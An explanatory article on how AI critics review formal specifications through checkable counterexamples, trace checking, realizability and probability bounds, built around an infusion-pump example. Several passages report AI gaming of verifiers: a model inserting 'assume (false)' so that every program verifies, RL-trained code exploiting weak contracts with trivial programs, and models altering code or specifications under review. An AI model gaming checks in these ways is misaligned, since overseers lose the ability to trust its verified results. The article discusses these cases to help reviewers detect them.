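# Checkable counterexamples and prose objections in AI reviews of formal specifications

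## Specifications, traces and what a critique claims

A formal specification is a statement in a language with exact mathematical rules. It divides the possible behaviors of a system into permitted and forbidden ones. Engineers write specifications for software, hardware and medical devices so that a program can check the system against them. If the engineers wrote down something other than what they meant, a system can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. So somebody has to review the specification itself, and AI systems now do some of that reviewing.

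An AI system in this role, the critic, can return a checkable counterexample or write a prose objection. A checkable counterexample is a concrete object, such as a record of one run of the specified system, that the critic claims the specification treats wrongly. A separate program, the checker, can confirm that the specification permits or forbids the run. A prose objection is a criticism in natural language with no object for a program to check. Most experiments on such reviews have used specifications of programs, and it is a separate question how far their results carry over to specifications of how an AI system should behave.

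A checkable counterexample doesn't settle whether a critique is right, because the checker confirms only one part of what the critic is claiming. The other parts are easiest to see in a small example.

### A pump, a formula and three traces

Suppose some engineers want the following from an infusion pump, a device that delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream. When an alarm sounds the pump must stop, and it must stay stopped until a nurse acknowledges the alarm. They write this in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements whose truth changes over time:

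G(alarm → (stopped U ack))

The formula has three variables, which make up the specification's vocabulary. At each time step, *alarm* is true if the alarm is sounding, *stopped* is true if the pump is not delivering drug, and *ack* is true if a nurse acknowledges the alarm at that step. A trace records the value of each variable at every step of one run. In LTL, a trace is infinitely long.

The operators are easiest to read from the inside out:

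- *stopped U ack* ("until") holds at a step if *ack* is true then or at some later step, and *stopped* is true at every step before that. So the acknowledgement has to come eventually. At the step where it comes, the pump may be stopped or running.
- The arrow means "if, then". Where *alarm* is true, the until-condition must hold from that step on. Where *alarm* is false, the whole if-then statement counts as true, whatever the pump does.
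- *G* ("globally") requires the if-then statement to hold at every step.

The example resembles a real one. Murphy and colleagues (2024) checked a model of an infusion pump against the requirement that, after a dose-rate alarm, the pump gives no infusion until someone clears the alarm. The check was part of their work on *PLACIDUS*, a method for building safety arguments about whole product families.

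Now take three traces. The table lists the variables that are true at each step; all others are false.

| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Every later step | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stopped | stopped | stopped | permitted |
| B | none | alarm, ack | none | permitted |
| C | none | alarm, stopped | stopped | forbidden |

In trace A no alarm ever sounds and the pump never runs, so the patient gets no drug. The formula permits this because it constrains the pump only from an alarm onward. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024), which works from the published requirements of a pain-relief pump, describes the device's primary function as delivering the appropriate amount of drug automatically and safely. A pump that behaves like trace A is safe in one sense but useless, and whoever wrote the formula cannot have wanted it.

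In trace B the alarm and the acknowledgement fall in the same step, and the pump never stops. The formula permits this too, because *ack* is already true and there are no earlier steps at which *stopped* has to hold. I expect reasonable people to disagree about whether this is a fault. One engineer might say that a nurse at the bedside has seen the problem and dealt with it, and that interrupting the drug would do more harm than good. Another might point to the sentence they started from, which requires the pump to stop when an alarm sounds. She might add that a jammed acknowledge button would produce the same pattern at every alarm, so the pump would never stop.

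In trace C the alarm sounds, the pump stops, and nobody ever comes. The formula forbids this because *U* requires an eventual acknowledgement. But the pump did what its engineers wanted, and the missing acknowledgement had to come from a nurse. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a study that discusses the risks of automated drug delivery, points out that alarms on existing pumps need a clinician to be physically present to respond. The engineers can repair the formula by replacing *U* with the "weak until" *W*, which keeps the pump stopped until an acknowledgement arrives without requiring that one ever does. The repaired formula permits trace C and still permits A and B.

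### Too weak and too strong

Intent is what the authors want the specification to permit and forbid, whether or not they have written it down. P is the set of traces that the specification permits, and I is the set that the authors intend it to permit. The specification is too weak if some trace in P lies outside I, and too strong if some trace in I lies outside P. Trace A shows that the pump formula is too weak, and trace C shows that it is also too strong.

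A specification can be too weak and too strong at once, because it can permit some things the requirement forbids while forbidding others the requirement permits. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) used a model of a university with the requirement that only students can enrol in courses. The wrong version their students wrote most often was that no professor is enrolled in anything. In this model a person can be a professor and a student, or neither. The wrong version therefore forbids a professor who is also a student from enrolling, and it permits someone who is neither to enrol. It also passed two test cases that GPT-5 had written from the requirement, one that the specification should permit and one that it should forbid.

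Writing I as a set makes intent look more definite than it is. Trace B belongs to P, but the engineers may never have considered such a case, so whether it belongs to I may have no answer until they decide.

Faults like the one in trace C are fairly common. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of how people read and write LTL, using students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who already knew the notation. When translating English sentences into formulas, the 57 students in one round got 47% of their answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, half of those students took *U* for the weak until at least once, as did two of the researchers and nine of the eleven students in a later round, who explained their reasoning aloud. Anyone who misreads *U* this way would think the pump formula permits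 trace C.

Greenman and colleagues found another misreading of *U*, in which the left-hand condition must become false as soon as the right-hand one becomes true. On this reading, the pump would have to restart at the step when the nurse acknowledges the alarm, but the formula does not require that.

### Two senses of "counterexample"

In verification, a counterexample is a run of a system that breaks the specification. An engineer gives the formula and a model of the pump to a program called a model checker, which searches for a run of the model that the formula forbids. This tests the pump against the specification. A review of the specification tests the specification against intent, so a counterexample is a behavior on which the two differ, and the pump need not exist yet. Checkable counterexamples from an AI critic are of this second kind.

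Confusing the two senses leads to practical mistakes. A pump that always behaved like trace A would pass verification, because A breaks no rule. But if a pump model allows for the nurse failing to appear, the model checker would return trace C as a violation of the formula, and an engineer who trusted the formula might try to fix a pump that already works.

Two published formulas show why a clean verification result is little evidence that a specification is right. In the 2024 case study, the pump must give no dose until someone clears the alarm. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) uses a pump built from the same base model, but requires only that it give no dose at the step immediately after the alarm. A trace in which the pump pauses for one step and then resumes while the alarm is still active violates the earlier formula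 but satisfies the later one. The model checker found no violations in either case. The team also reworded the requirement in English, so neither formula is necessarily a mistake, but deciding which is right requires knowing what the hospital wants. Both papers note that evidence that the formalization is correct still has to come from somewhere else.

Software engineers have an older pair of terms for this division of labor. Verification asks "did we build the software right?", in the wording that Cunha and Macedo use, and validation asks "did we build the right software?" The US Food and Drug Administration draws the line in much the same place for medical devices. The FDA's guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) treats verification as evidence that the output of a development phase meets the requirements specified for that phase. Its definition of validation includes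 confirming that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses". The guidance also warns that many textbooks and journal articles use the two words interchangeably. (A later FDA guidance replaces only a section on production and quality-system software, so these definitions still stand.)

Reviewing a specification is validation. Cunha and Macedo argue that validation can't be fully automated, because it lies between the formal and the informal and needs the judgment of the system's stakeholders. A checkable counterexample adds to that judgment one fact that a machine can establish with certainty.

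### An objection without a trace

Suppose the critic writes "Nothing limits the dose rate" instead of returning a trace for the pump formula. This objection is true and arguably more serious than trace B. A pump could satisfy the formula while delivering ten times the safe dose all day, as long as it stopped for alarms.

But no trace over *alarm*, *stopped* and *ack* can show the problem. When the pump is running, the trace records only that *stopped* is false, so the same trace describes a pump running at a safe rate and one running at a lethal rate. To turn the objection into a counterexample, somebody would first have to add a variable for the flow rate to the vocabulary, which is a decision about what the specification should cover.

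The engineers might also reasonably reply that the limit may be in another document, since *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* reports that pumps in clinical use routinely have software limits on maximum dose and infusion rate. The checker can't evaluate that reply either. It can confirm that the formula contains no variable for the flow rate, but not that the formula should have one.

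### The four claims in a critique

A critic that submits trace A as evidence that the pump formula is too weak is making four claims:

1. The specification permits this trace.
2. The symbols in it mean what the reader takes them to mean.
3. The behavior it describes could happen.
4. The behavior is unintended.

The only claim the checker can settle by itself is that the specification permits the trace. It evaluates the formula on the trace using the definitions of the operators, which is a routine computation even when the trace never ends. This protects the reader against a critic that has misread *U*, which is useful because people often misread it.

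The checker gives no such protection for the variables, because it treats *stopped* as just a name that is true at some steps and false at others. A reader will probably assume that *stopped* means no flow at all, but in some pumps it might not. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) includes a requirement that an infusion pump not exceed a "Keep Vein Open" rate during a serious alarm. If *stopped* means "at or below that rate", the patient in trace A may be getting a trickle of drug. The trace is still bad, but the critic's claim that no drug flows would then be false. A pump that trickles drug through every alarm would also satisfy the formula, and a reader who took *stopped* literally would not realize this.

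Whether the behavior could happen depends on the pump and its environment. Trace A is plausible because faulty software might never start the pump. Trace B cannot happen if the pump reads the acknowledge button only at the step after the alarm begins, because the two events then never coincide. The engineers may also rely on an environment assumption, a statement of what the environment can and cannot do, such as "no nurse acknowledges an alarm before it has sounded for one step". If they left that assumption out of the formula, the checker will still correctly report that the formula permits B.

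The remaining question is intent, which nobody will dispute for trace A. People will dispute it for trace B, and the wording of the original requirement may not settle the matter. Cunha and Macedo met this problem with the requirement that "a professor cannot teach colleagues". In their reference answer, colleagues are professors who teach some course together. GPT-5, like many of the students, interpreted colleagues as any other professors, so its test cases conflicted with the reference. The tests were faithful to one reading of an ambiguous word, and a person had to decide which reading counted. How reliably people make such decisions has to be measured by experiment.

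Safety engineers already divide arguments in roughly this way. In an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for use, Murphy, Viger and colleagues break a claim about alarms into three smaller ones: that the formula correctly expresses the property, that the model checker found no violations, and that this result means there are none. The model checker's output supports the second claim, and expert opinion supports the other two. Their example evaluates a system rather than a specification, but as in a critique, the program's output supports only one claim and the rest depend on human judgment.

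When a critic objects that a specification is too strong, the claims about permission and intent are reversed. With trace C, the critic claims that the formula forbids the trace and that the engineers would want it permitted. The checker can confirm that the formula forbids it. But the engineers could still answer that they never meant the specification to cover a hospital where no nurse ever comes, and the checker could not show that they were wrong.

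## How a machine confirms that a specification permits a trace

The critic can't write out every step of an infinite trace, so it has to send a finite representation. The usual choice is a lasso, which consists of some opening steps followed by a loop that repeats forever. Trace C is a lasso because every step from step 2 onward is the same. A checker can store it as three positions and a note that position 2 is its own successor.

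Some traces aren't lassos. A pump could run for one step, stop, run for two steps, stop, run for three, and so on, never settling into a repeating cycle. But a critic loses little by ignoring such traces, because an LTL formula that permits any trace at all permits some lasso. Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006), in *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, use this fact to search systems for faulty runs of limited length. *Tighter Construction of Tight Büchi Automata* states that if a system with finitely many states violates an LTL formula, some lasso shows the violation. So if somebody could write the engineers' intent in LTL, and it disagreed with the specification, there would be a lasso that one permits and the other doesn't.

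### Labelling the positions

The checker works out which parts of the formula are true at each position. It starts with the variables, whose values it reads off the trace, and works up to the whole formula. For the arrow it needs only the labels at the same position. *U* and *G* also depend on what comes next:

- *stopped U ack* holds at a position if *ack* holds there, or if *stopped* holds there and *stopped U ack* holds at the next position.
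- *G φ* holds at a position if *φ* holds there and *G φ* holds at the next position.

The checker applies these rules backward from the end of the trace, which works until it reaches the loop. At position 2 of trace C, *ack* is false and *stopped* is true, and the next position is position 2 again. The rule for *U* therefore reduces to "*stopped U ack* holds at position 2 if it holds at position 2", which is consistent with the formula being either true or false there.

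Biere and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the formula "eventually *p*" and a single state that loops to itself, with *p* false. A solver that accepts any label consistent with the one-step rule can label the formula true, and so wrongly conclude that *p* eventually happens.

The remedy is to set the starting label for each operator. For *U*, the checker starts with false everywhere and changes a label to true only when the rule forces it to, because *U* requires that something eventually happen. For *G*, it starts with true and changes a label to false only when forced, because only a failure at some position can make *G* false. The checker goes round the loop until no label changes. Weak until, *W*, follows the same one-step rule as *U* but starts from true, because it is satisfied if the pump stays stopped forever.

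Here are the labels for trace C under the original formula and the repaired one:

| Subformula | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 (repeats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | false | true | false |
| stopped | false | true | true |
| ack | false | false | false |
| stopped U ack | false | false | false |
| alarm → (stopped U ack) | true | false | true |
| G(alarm → (stopped U ack)) | **false** | false | true |
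| stopped W ack | false | true | true |
| alarm → (stopped W ack) | true | true | true |
| G(alarm → (stopped W ack)) | **true** | true | true |

The verdict is the label of the whole formula at position 0. With *U*, position 2 keeps its starting label of false because no acknowledgement occurs to change it. That makes *stopped U ack* false at position 1, where the alarm sounds, so the if-then statement fails there and *G* fails at positions 1 and 0. With *W*, position 2 keeps its starting label of true, position 1 gets the same label, and nothing fails.

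A longer loop can need a second trip. Suppose positions 2 and 3 alternate forever, with *ack* true at position 2 and *alarm* and *stopped* true at position 3. Going backward, the checker reaches position 3 first. It leaves *stopped U ack* false there, because *ack* is false at position 3 and the next position, 2, still has its starting label of false. Position 2 then becomes true because *ack* is true there. On the second trip position 3 becomes true, and nothing changes after that. Two trips are always enough for a single *U*, because the first gives the right label at the start of the loop.

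### Checking a trace and finding one

The pump formula has six subformulas, counting the variables, and trace C has three positions, so the checker fills in 18 labels. In general, the work grows roughly with the size of the formula times the length of the trace. Markey and Schnoebelen (2003), in *Model Checking a Path (Preliminary Report)*, found that specialized algorithms can usually solve this problem efficiently for finite runs and lassos. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds*, describe the backward pass for finite runs, in which updating each subformula takes constant time per step. They also proved that many processors can share the work efficiently, which is useful for building monitors into hardware. According to *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (2013), it is still unknown how far below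 polynomial time the problem lies.

Finding a trace is much harder. A critic that wants a pump trace with some bad feature has to find one that satisfies both the specification and a description of the feature, if such a trace exists. Sistla and Clarke analyzed this satisfiability problem in 1985. As *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (2008) reports, they showed that it is either NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which temporal operators the formulas may use. With *U* it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as anything else in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for one. (This is a worst case. A solver would find traces for the pump formula immediately.)

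The shortest suitable trace can be extremely long. A fairly short formula can force 30 variables to behave like the digits of a binary counter, and such a trace runs for about a billion steps before it repeats. Checking it would take time proportional to those billion steps, so a polynomial-time check helps only when the trace is short. Compressing the trace doesn't solve this in general. *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words* (2014) cites a proof that checking LTL is PSPACE-complete when the input is a small program that generates the trace instead of the trace itself.

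The difficulty of checking a trace also depends on the logic. The same paper covers TPTL, a logic in which a formula can store a number at one step and compare it with numbers at later steps. If a formula may use any number of these stores, checking a single trace is PSPACE-complete even when the trace is written out. MTL, which adds time limits such as "within 30 seconds", has an efficient parallel algorithm for checking finite traces. An engineer who wants fast checks therefore has a reason to choose a less expressive logic.

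For short traces and plain LTL, checking a trace is easier than finding one, so a reviewer can use the critic's traces without trusting the critic. The verdict depends only on the formula and the trace, so she doesn't need to know whether the critic is honest, or whether it ran a solver, reasoned its way to trace A or guessed. Rejecting a bad trace takes a fraction of a second of computing time. If the critic had instead written "the formula permits a pump that never runs", she would have to work out for herself whether that was true.

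### What a finite prefix proves

Critics may leave off the loop. A log from a test run, for instance, simply stops after some number of steps. What the checker can conclude from it depends on whether the run ended there or the recording did:

| Opening steps | If the run ended there | If the run goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing true for two steps | permitted | undecided |
| Nothing true; then alarm, stopped; then stopped | forbidden | undecided |
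| Nothing true; then alarm with the pump running and no ack | forbidden | forbidden |

The middle column follows the finite-path version of LTL that Kuhtz and Finkbeiner use, where *U* fails unless the acknowledgement arrives by the last position. The right-hand column gives the verdict of a three-valued monitor, which returns "true" if every continuation of the steps so far satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. The monitor can never return "true" for the pump formula, because an alarm could still sound at the next step while the pump keeps running.

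The difference arises because the formula combines two kinds of requirement. *Stopped U ack* is equivalent to *stopped W ack* together with "eventually *ack*". The *W* part is a safety property, which means that any trace that violates it does so by some identifiable step, after which no continuation can satisfy it. The "eventually" part is a liveness property, which means that any finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider showed in the 1980s that every property of infinite traces is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner apply this to monitoring, where a finite prefix can't refute an unbounded liveness property or confirm an unbounded safety property. However many opening steps of trace C the critic sends, they can't show that the formula forbids it.

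It is also easy to mistake "not yet violated" for "can still turn out well". Suppose the engineers add a second clause saying that stopping the pump disables its acknowledge button for good:

G(stopped → G ¬ack)

Another example has two steps, with nothing true at the first and *alarm* and *stopped* true at the second. Each clause on its own has a continuation that satisfies it. But the original clause now requires a later acknowledgement and the new one forbids it, so no continuation satisfies both. A tool that monitors each clause separately would report no violation, and a critic could present the two steps as the start of a permitted run when no such run exists. The combined specification permits an alarm only if the acknowledgement comes at the same step and the pump is running, as in trace B.

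To confirm that a prefix has a permitted continuation, the checker would have to find one, which is the satisfiability problem with the opening steps fixed. Omitting the loop therefore moves this difficult search from the critic to the checker. Biere and colleagues avoid the search with a conservative rule. When their method finds no loop, it counts a finite path as satisfying a formula only if the steps shown guarantee this for every continuation. A reviewer could adopt the same rule, return any prefix that fails it, and ask for the rest of the lasso.

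### Input-output pairs and tests that should fail

Many program specifications consist of a precondition, which restricts the inputs the caller may supply, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. These specifications don't mention time, and the object to check is an input-output pair. The checker substitutes the two values into the conditions and tests whether the result is true.

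*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that a language model wrote for a Java method. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition requires the input to be between 'A' and 'z' in the character table. The postcondition says that if the input is a lower-case letter, the output lies between 'A' and 'Z'. OpenJML, which tries to prove that Java code meets its specification, accepted the specification without errors.

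The correct pair 'a' and 'A' satisfies this specification, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal any problem. A negative test uses a pair that the specification ought to reject, such as 'a' and 'B'. Substituting these values gives "if 'a' is lower case, then 'B' lies between 'A' and 'Z'", which is true. The specification therefore accepts a pair it should reject, which shows that the postcondition is too weak. The pair 'Q' and '7' is also accepted, because the postcondition doesn't restrict the output for upper-case inputs. The weakest possible postcondition, "true", accepts every pair.

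The precondition, by contrast, is too strong. It excludes '+', an input that the method handles correctly. Because a postcondition applies only to inputs that the precondition allows, the specification accepts any output for '+'. A precondition that is too strong can therefore also hide bad outputs. Misu and colleagues score the two conditions separately because the repair here is to loosen the precondition and tighten the postcondition. Among nearly 15,000 specifications that OpenJML had accepted in their experiments, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both held on most correct pairs and rejected most wrong ones.

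Spec-Harness gets its correct pairs by running a reference version of the method, and its wrong pairs by altering the outputs, for example by adding 1 to an integer. This is reliable only if the altered outputs are wrong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that searches for the number 4 in the sorted list 1, 4, 4, 6. With positions counted from 0, the answers 1 and 2 are both right. If the reference program returns 1, adding 1 produces another right answer, and a specification that correctly permits it would score lower. When no reference program exists, somebody has to decide which outputs are wrong by judging what the method is intended to do.

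Faria and colleagues use positive tests that can still expose a weak postcondition. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. When a Dafny test calls the search method and asserts that the answer is 0, the verifier checks the assertion using only the method's specification, not its code. The assertion passes only if the specification rules out every other answer. Their example of a faulty postcondition requires the number at the returned position to be the one the caller wanted, but only if that position lies inside the list. This permits a returned position of 17 in a list of four numbers, so the assertion fails even though the program would return 0.

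Negative tests work for sequences of actions too. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) describes a message queue with the rule that no failed message may carry the label "sensitive". Given only this rule, GPT-5.5 produced a design that obeys it by removing the label from sensitive messages when they fail, which a security-minded user would not want. The researchers then supplied one sequence that the design should permit and one that it should reject. With these, GPT-5.5 produced the intended design on the first attempt, and a program could check the result against both sequences.

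### When the solver answers "unknown"

Substituting values settles the matter only if what remains is a finite calculation. "Every number in the list is positive" is fine, because the list has an end. "There is an integer whose square is *x*" is harder, because a checker can't try every integer. Verifiers hand such statements to an SMT solver, a program that searches for proofs about numbers, lists and similar objects. The search may run out of time, or the solver may give up and answer "unknown". (One alternative is to require specifications that can run as programs, as in the benchmark Verus-SpecGym.)

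Solvers can fail to prove simple true statements without help. In one of the Dafny tests from Faria and colleagues, the verifier needs the extra line "2 * 2 == 4" as a hint to confirm that 4 is a perfect square. Of their 110 programs, 56% needed hints, many of them in the test code. A failed assertion may therefore mean that the specification is too weak, or only that a hint is missing.

Misu and colleagues deal with this by attempting two proofs, one that the specification accepts the pair and one that it rejects the pair. If neither succeeds within 300 seconds, they count the check as undecided and leave it out of the score. Some specifications use helper functions that have their own conditions. If those conditions contradict each other, a solver can prove anything, including that the specification both accepts and rejects the same pair. For specifications with such helper functions, they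 therefore count a verdict only if exactly one proof succeeds.

They criticize an earlier benchmark, FormalBench, which plants small bugs in a program and counts a bug as detected whenever verification fails, even if the failure is a timeout. For the case-swapping method, the empty specification scored 0.09 instead of zero because the verifier failed to prove an unrelated range check in the altered code, and FormalBench counted this as a detected bug.

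A solver's failure to prove that a specification forbids a pair is no evidence that the specification permits it, so a reviewer should treat an undecided pair as an open question. But dropping undecided cases may leave a specification full of difficult quantifiers with a score based only on its easy parts.

### What the reviewer still has to trust

The reviewer now has to trust the checker instead of the critic, and checkers have bugs. Misu and colleagues discarded 64 results for which OpenJML reported both successful verification and an internal error.

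The parser, which turns a formula's text into the structure that the checker evaluates, can also change a verdict. If an engineer leaves out the inner brackets and writes G(alarm → stopped U ack), a parser could group it as G((alarm → stopped) U ack). That formula requires acknowledgements to keep coming forever, whether or not an alarm has sounded, so it forbids trace A, which the intended formula permits. A tool's settings can have a similar effect. Misu and colleagues ran OpenJML with an option that silently forbids null (missing) inputs, so the same written precondition is stronger with the option on than with it off.

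The checker must also receive the right text. In the Spec-Harness experiments, 5.6% of the accepted specifications came with code that the language model had changed, usually in the body of the method, so the verifier had proved something about a different program. A critic could change a specification in the same way, by accident or on purpose. If it submits trace C with a copy of the pump formula in which *W* has replaced *U*, the checker will correctly confirm that this copy permits the trace. To guard against this, the reviewer takes the specification from her own records and accepts only the trace from the critic.

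The need to trust the checker is harder to remove, but a certifying algorithm can reduce it by returning evidence for its answer that a much simpler program can check. For the pump formula, the evidence could be the table of labels plus a countdown for each position where *stopped U ack* is true, giving the number of steps until the acknowledgement. The simpler program confirms that the labels follow the one-step rules and that each countdown drops by one at the next position until it reaches zero at an *ack*. It doesn't have to go round the loop to find stable labels. If a faulty checker labelled *stopped U ack* true at position 2 of trace C, the countdown there would have to drop by one at the next position, which is position 2 itself, so no number works.

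Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues did this for a richer temporal logic in *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2026). Their monitoring tool, WhyMon, explains each verdict with a proof tree. WhyMon itself is unverified, but the team proved that the program that checks its proof trees is correct. A bug in WhyMon can therefore produce a bad proof tree, but the checker should reject it.

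They carried out that proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant built around a small kernel. Only the kernel can establish a theorem, by applying a short list of logical rules. The rest of Isabelle can search for proofs by any method, because a mistake there leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. A user still has to trust the kernel, the compiler and the hardware, and somebody has to read the definitions. If the formalization defined *U* as weak until, the kernel would accept a valid proof that a checker is correct, even though that checker would permit trace C.

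## Specifications that a single trace cannot test

For some specifications, knowing that a trace is permitted is misleading or useless, so the critic has to submit something larger, such as a whole program or several traces together.

### A trace that no correct system produces

Suppose a specification with one input and one output requires that the system output 1 at step 0 or that the input be 0 at step 1. In LTL this is *out ∨ X ¬in*, where *X* means "at the next step". Suppose also that the engineers never want output 0 at step 0. A critic submits a trace with output 0 at step 0 and input 0 at step 1, and the checker correctly confirms that the formula permits it, so the specification looks too weak.

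But a system must choose its output at step 0 before it receives the next input. If it outputs 0 and the next input is 1, it violates the specification. To satisfy the formula on every input, it must output 1 at step 0. So no system that passes verification will produce the critic's trace, and the engineers have little reason to change the formula.

Abadi, Lamport and Wolper (1989), in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, describe this situation as a game. The system and its environment take turns extending a trace, and the system wins if the specification permits the resulting trace. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, define the realizable part of a specification as the set of behaviors that winning strategies can produce. In the example,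 these are the traces with output 1 at step 0. To show that a bad system could pass verification, a critic needs a trace from the realizable part.

The pump formula has no realizable part. The pump controls only *stopped*, so if the environment supplies the inputs of trace C, the formula is false whatever the pump does. Abadi and colleagues warn about the danger of specifying something outside the implementor's control. The repaired formula, with *W*, is realizable, and trace A is in its realizable part, because a pump that never runs satisfies the formula on every input.

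Whether trace B is in the realizable part depends on timing. If the pump sees the alarm and the acknowledgement before it decides whether to run at that step, it can keep running. If it has to decide first, an unacknowledged alarm could sound at any step, so only a pump that never runs meets the repaired formula, even though the formula permits many traces in which the pump runs.

To test whether a trace is in the realizable part, a tool can add a requirement that the outputs match the trace whenever the inputs do, and then check whether the combined specification is realizable. This takes far more computation than checking the trace. For finite-state processes, Abadi and colleagues proved that deciding realizability is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE and takes at most exponential time. Deciding whether such a specification permits any behavior takes only polynomial time. Their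 realizability algorithm also produces a program that satisfies the specification. A critic who has found a program can submit it, so the reviewer doesn't need to repeat the search.

### Programs that verify and are still wrong

A program that meets the specification on every input but still does something unwanted proves that a correct system could behave that way. The reviewer runs the verifier on the program and then looks at what the program does.

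*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) automated this kind of review. The system translates programs from Dafny into Verus, a verification language for Rust. A language model writes the specification along with the code, so the verifier can't check whether the specification is right. In the exploit step, a model receives only the specification and tries to satisfy it with a simple program, such as one that returns an empty array. It gets 32 attempts, and if one of them verifies, the system discards the specification. This catches specifications that don't fix the length of an array, such as "every element of the result is positive", which is true of an empty result. The system collected 579 exploits, which it used as examples for later attempts.

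It is hard to tell how much the exploit step helped, because Aggarwal and colleagues removed it together with two other filters when they reran the system on 100 programs. The model soon learned to write "assume (false)", a debugging statement that makes any program verify, everywhere. One of the removed filters was a simple text search for that statement. A reviewer therefore has to ban such statements before she counts a program as a counterexample, since a program that verifies only because of "assume (false)" is no evidence about the specification.

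Reinforcement learning can find the same kind of program without anyone asking for it. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model to write Dafny code, using the verifier's result as the reward. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 (with partial credit for code that compiled but didn't verify). Tan inspected the outputs for five tasks. In one, Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's whole program was "result := 0". The verifier correctly accepted this program because the contract was far too weak. Tan calls this specification hacking.

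A second task among the five also had a trivial solution, but a correct one. Its contract required the result to equal a function called RemainingFarmArea, which the same file defined as *ab − a − b + 1*, and the model's program called that function. The task is a poor training exercise because the file already contains the answer, but the contract does determine the correct result. A short program that verifies is therefore a counterexample only if its output is wrong. AlphaVerus treats trivial programs as wrong by default, which is convenient but may discard good specifications of simple tasks.

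Five tasks can't show how common specification hacking was. Tan then had a language model score a larger collection of tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. In a new training run on these, the best held-out reward was 0.247. Some of the drop probably comes from removing contracts the model could exploit, but the filter also removed easy tasks, and the new collection drew on more sources.

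Checking a submitted program takes one run of the verifier, if the submission includes any proof hints the verifier needs. Finding the program can take much more work. AlphaVerus makes up to 32 attempts on each specification, and Tan's first training run made about 200,000 verifier calls, though it was meant to train a model rather than review contracts.

### Wanted behavior that no system can deliver

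Realizability also matters when a specification is too strong. Suppose the engineers in the step-0 example want a system that can output 0 at step 0. The formula rules out every system that would produce the trace, but they would miss this if they checked only the trace, because the trace itself satisfies the formula.

*Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2009) proposes a test for whether a specification is too weak or too strong. An engineer who dislikes some behavior of a system edits the trace to show what she wanted, setting each value to 0, 1 or "don't care". The tool turns the edited trace into a new guarantee that whenever the inputs match the trace, the outputs must match it too. If the specification is still realizable with this guarantee, the original was too weak and the guarantee is a possible repair. If a previously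 realizable specification becomes unrealizable, it was too strong, because no system can meet it and also behave as she wanted.

Their example is an arbiter that decides which of two devices may use a shared bus. The engineer wants an output called START to stay at 0 as long as a certain input keeps changing. Adding this made the specification unrealizable, and the tool then removed everything that didn't contribute to the conflict, including 90% of the 66 formulas about the system. Three guarantees remained besides the engineer's own:

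- Device 0 has the bus at the beginning.
- The bus can't change hands unless START is 1.
- If device 1 keeps requesting the bus, it must eventually get it.

If the input changes forever and device 1 requests the bus forever, START stays at 0, so device 1 never gets its turn. Könighofer and colleagues call such a sequence of inputs a countertrace, because no sequence of outputs can satisfy the specification for those inputs. An engineer can follow the argument by hand but still has to decide which requirement to give up.

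Some unrealizable specifications have no countertrace. For example, *G(y ↔ X x)* requires the output *y* at each step to equal the input *x* at the next step. Any fixed sequence of inputs has suitable outputs, which are the same sequence one step early. A system still can't meet the specification, because it would have to predict the next input. The evidence is instead a counterstrategy, a rule for choosing inputs in response to the outputs so far. Here the rule is to choose the opposite of the last output. The tool lets the engineer play the system's side against the counterstrategy to find out why she keeps losing.

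Könighofer and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using a restricted form of LTL that has efficient algorithms. On specifications where they had planted errors, finding the situations from which the environment can win took from 0.2 seconds to about 11 minutes on a 2 GHz computer. Their search for countertraces succeeded in about 80% of cases on the full specifications and in every case after the tool had reduced them. They hadn't yet tried the method on errors engineers had made by accident.

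### Bounds on probability

Suppose the specification for a delivery robot allows at most 0.001 collisions per trip, and a critic submits a trace in which the robot hits someone. The trace doesn't show whether the robot meets the bound, because a robot that collides on one trip in 2,000 meets it and will sometimes produce such a trace. A trace without a collision doesn't show this either. The bound limits how often a robot collides over all its trips, so the critic has to submit a robot instead of a single trace.

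Here is one that meets the bound. It drives perfectly except that it can't detect wheelchairs, and it hits every wheelchair user it meets. It meets one on 0.05% of its trips and never more than one per trip. Its collision rate is therefore

0.0005 × 1 + 0.9995 × 0 = 0.0005

which is half of what the specification allows. The evidence that the specification is too weak consists of a model of this robot and its surroundings, together with the calculation. In a realistic model the robot passes through many states, and the probability of a collision from each state is the weighted average of the probabilities from the states that can follow it. This gives one linear equation per state. A computer can solve these equations quickly for a small model, but the number of states can double with every yes-or-no variable that somebody adds.

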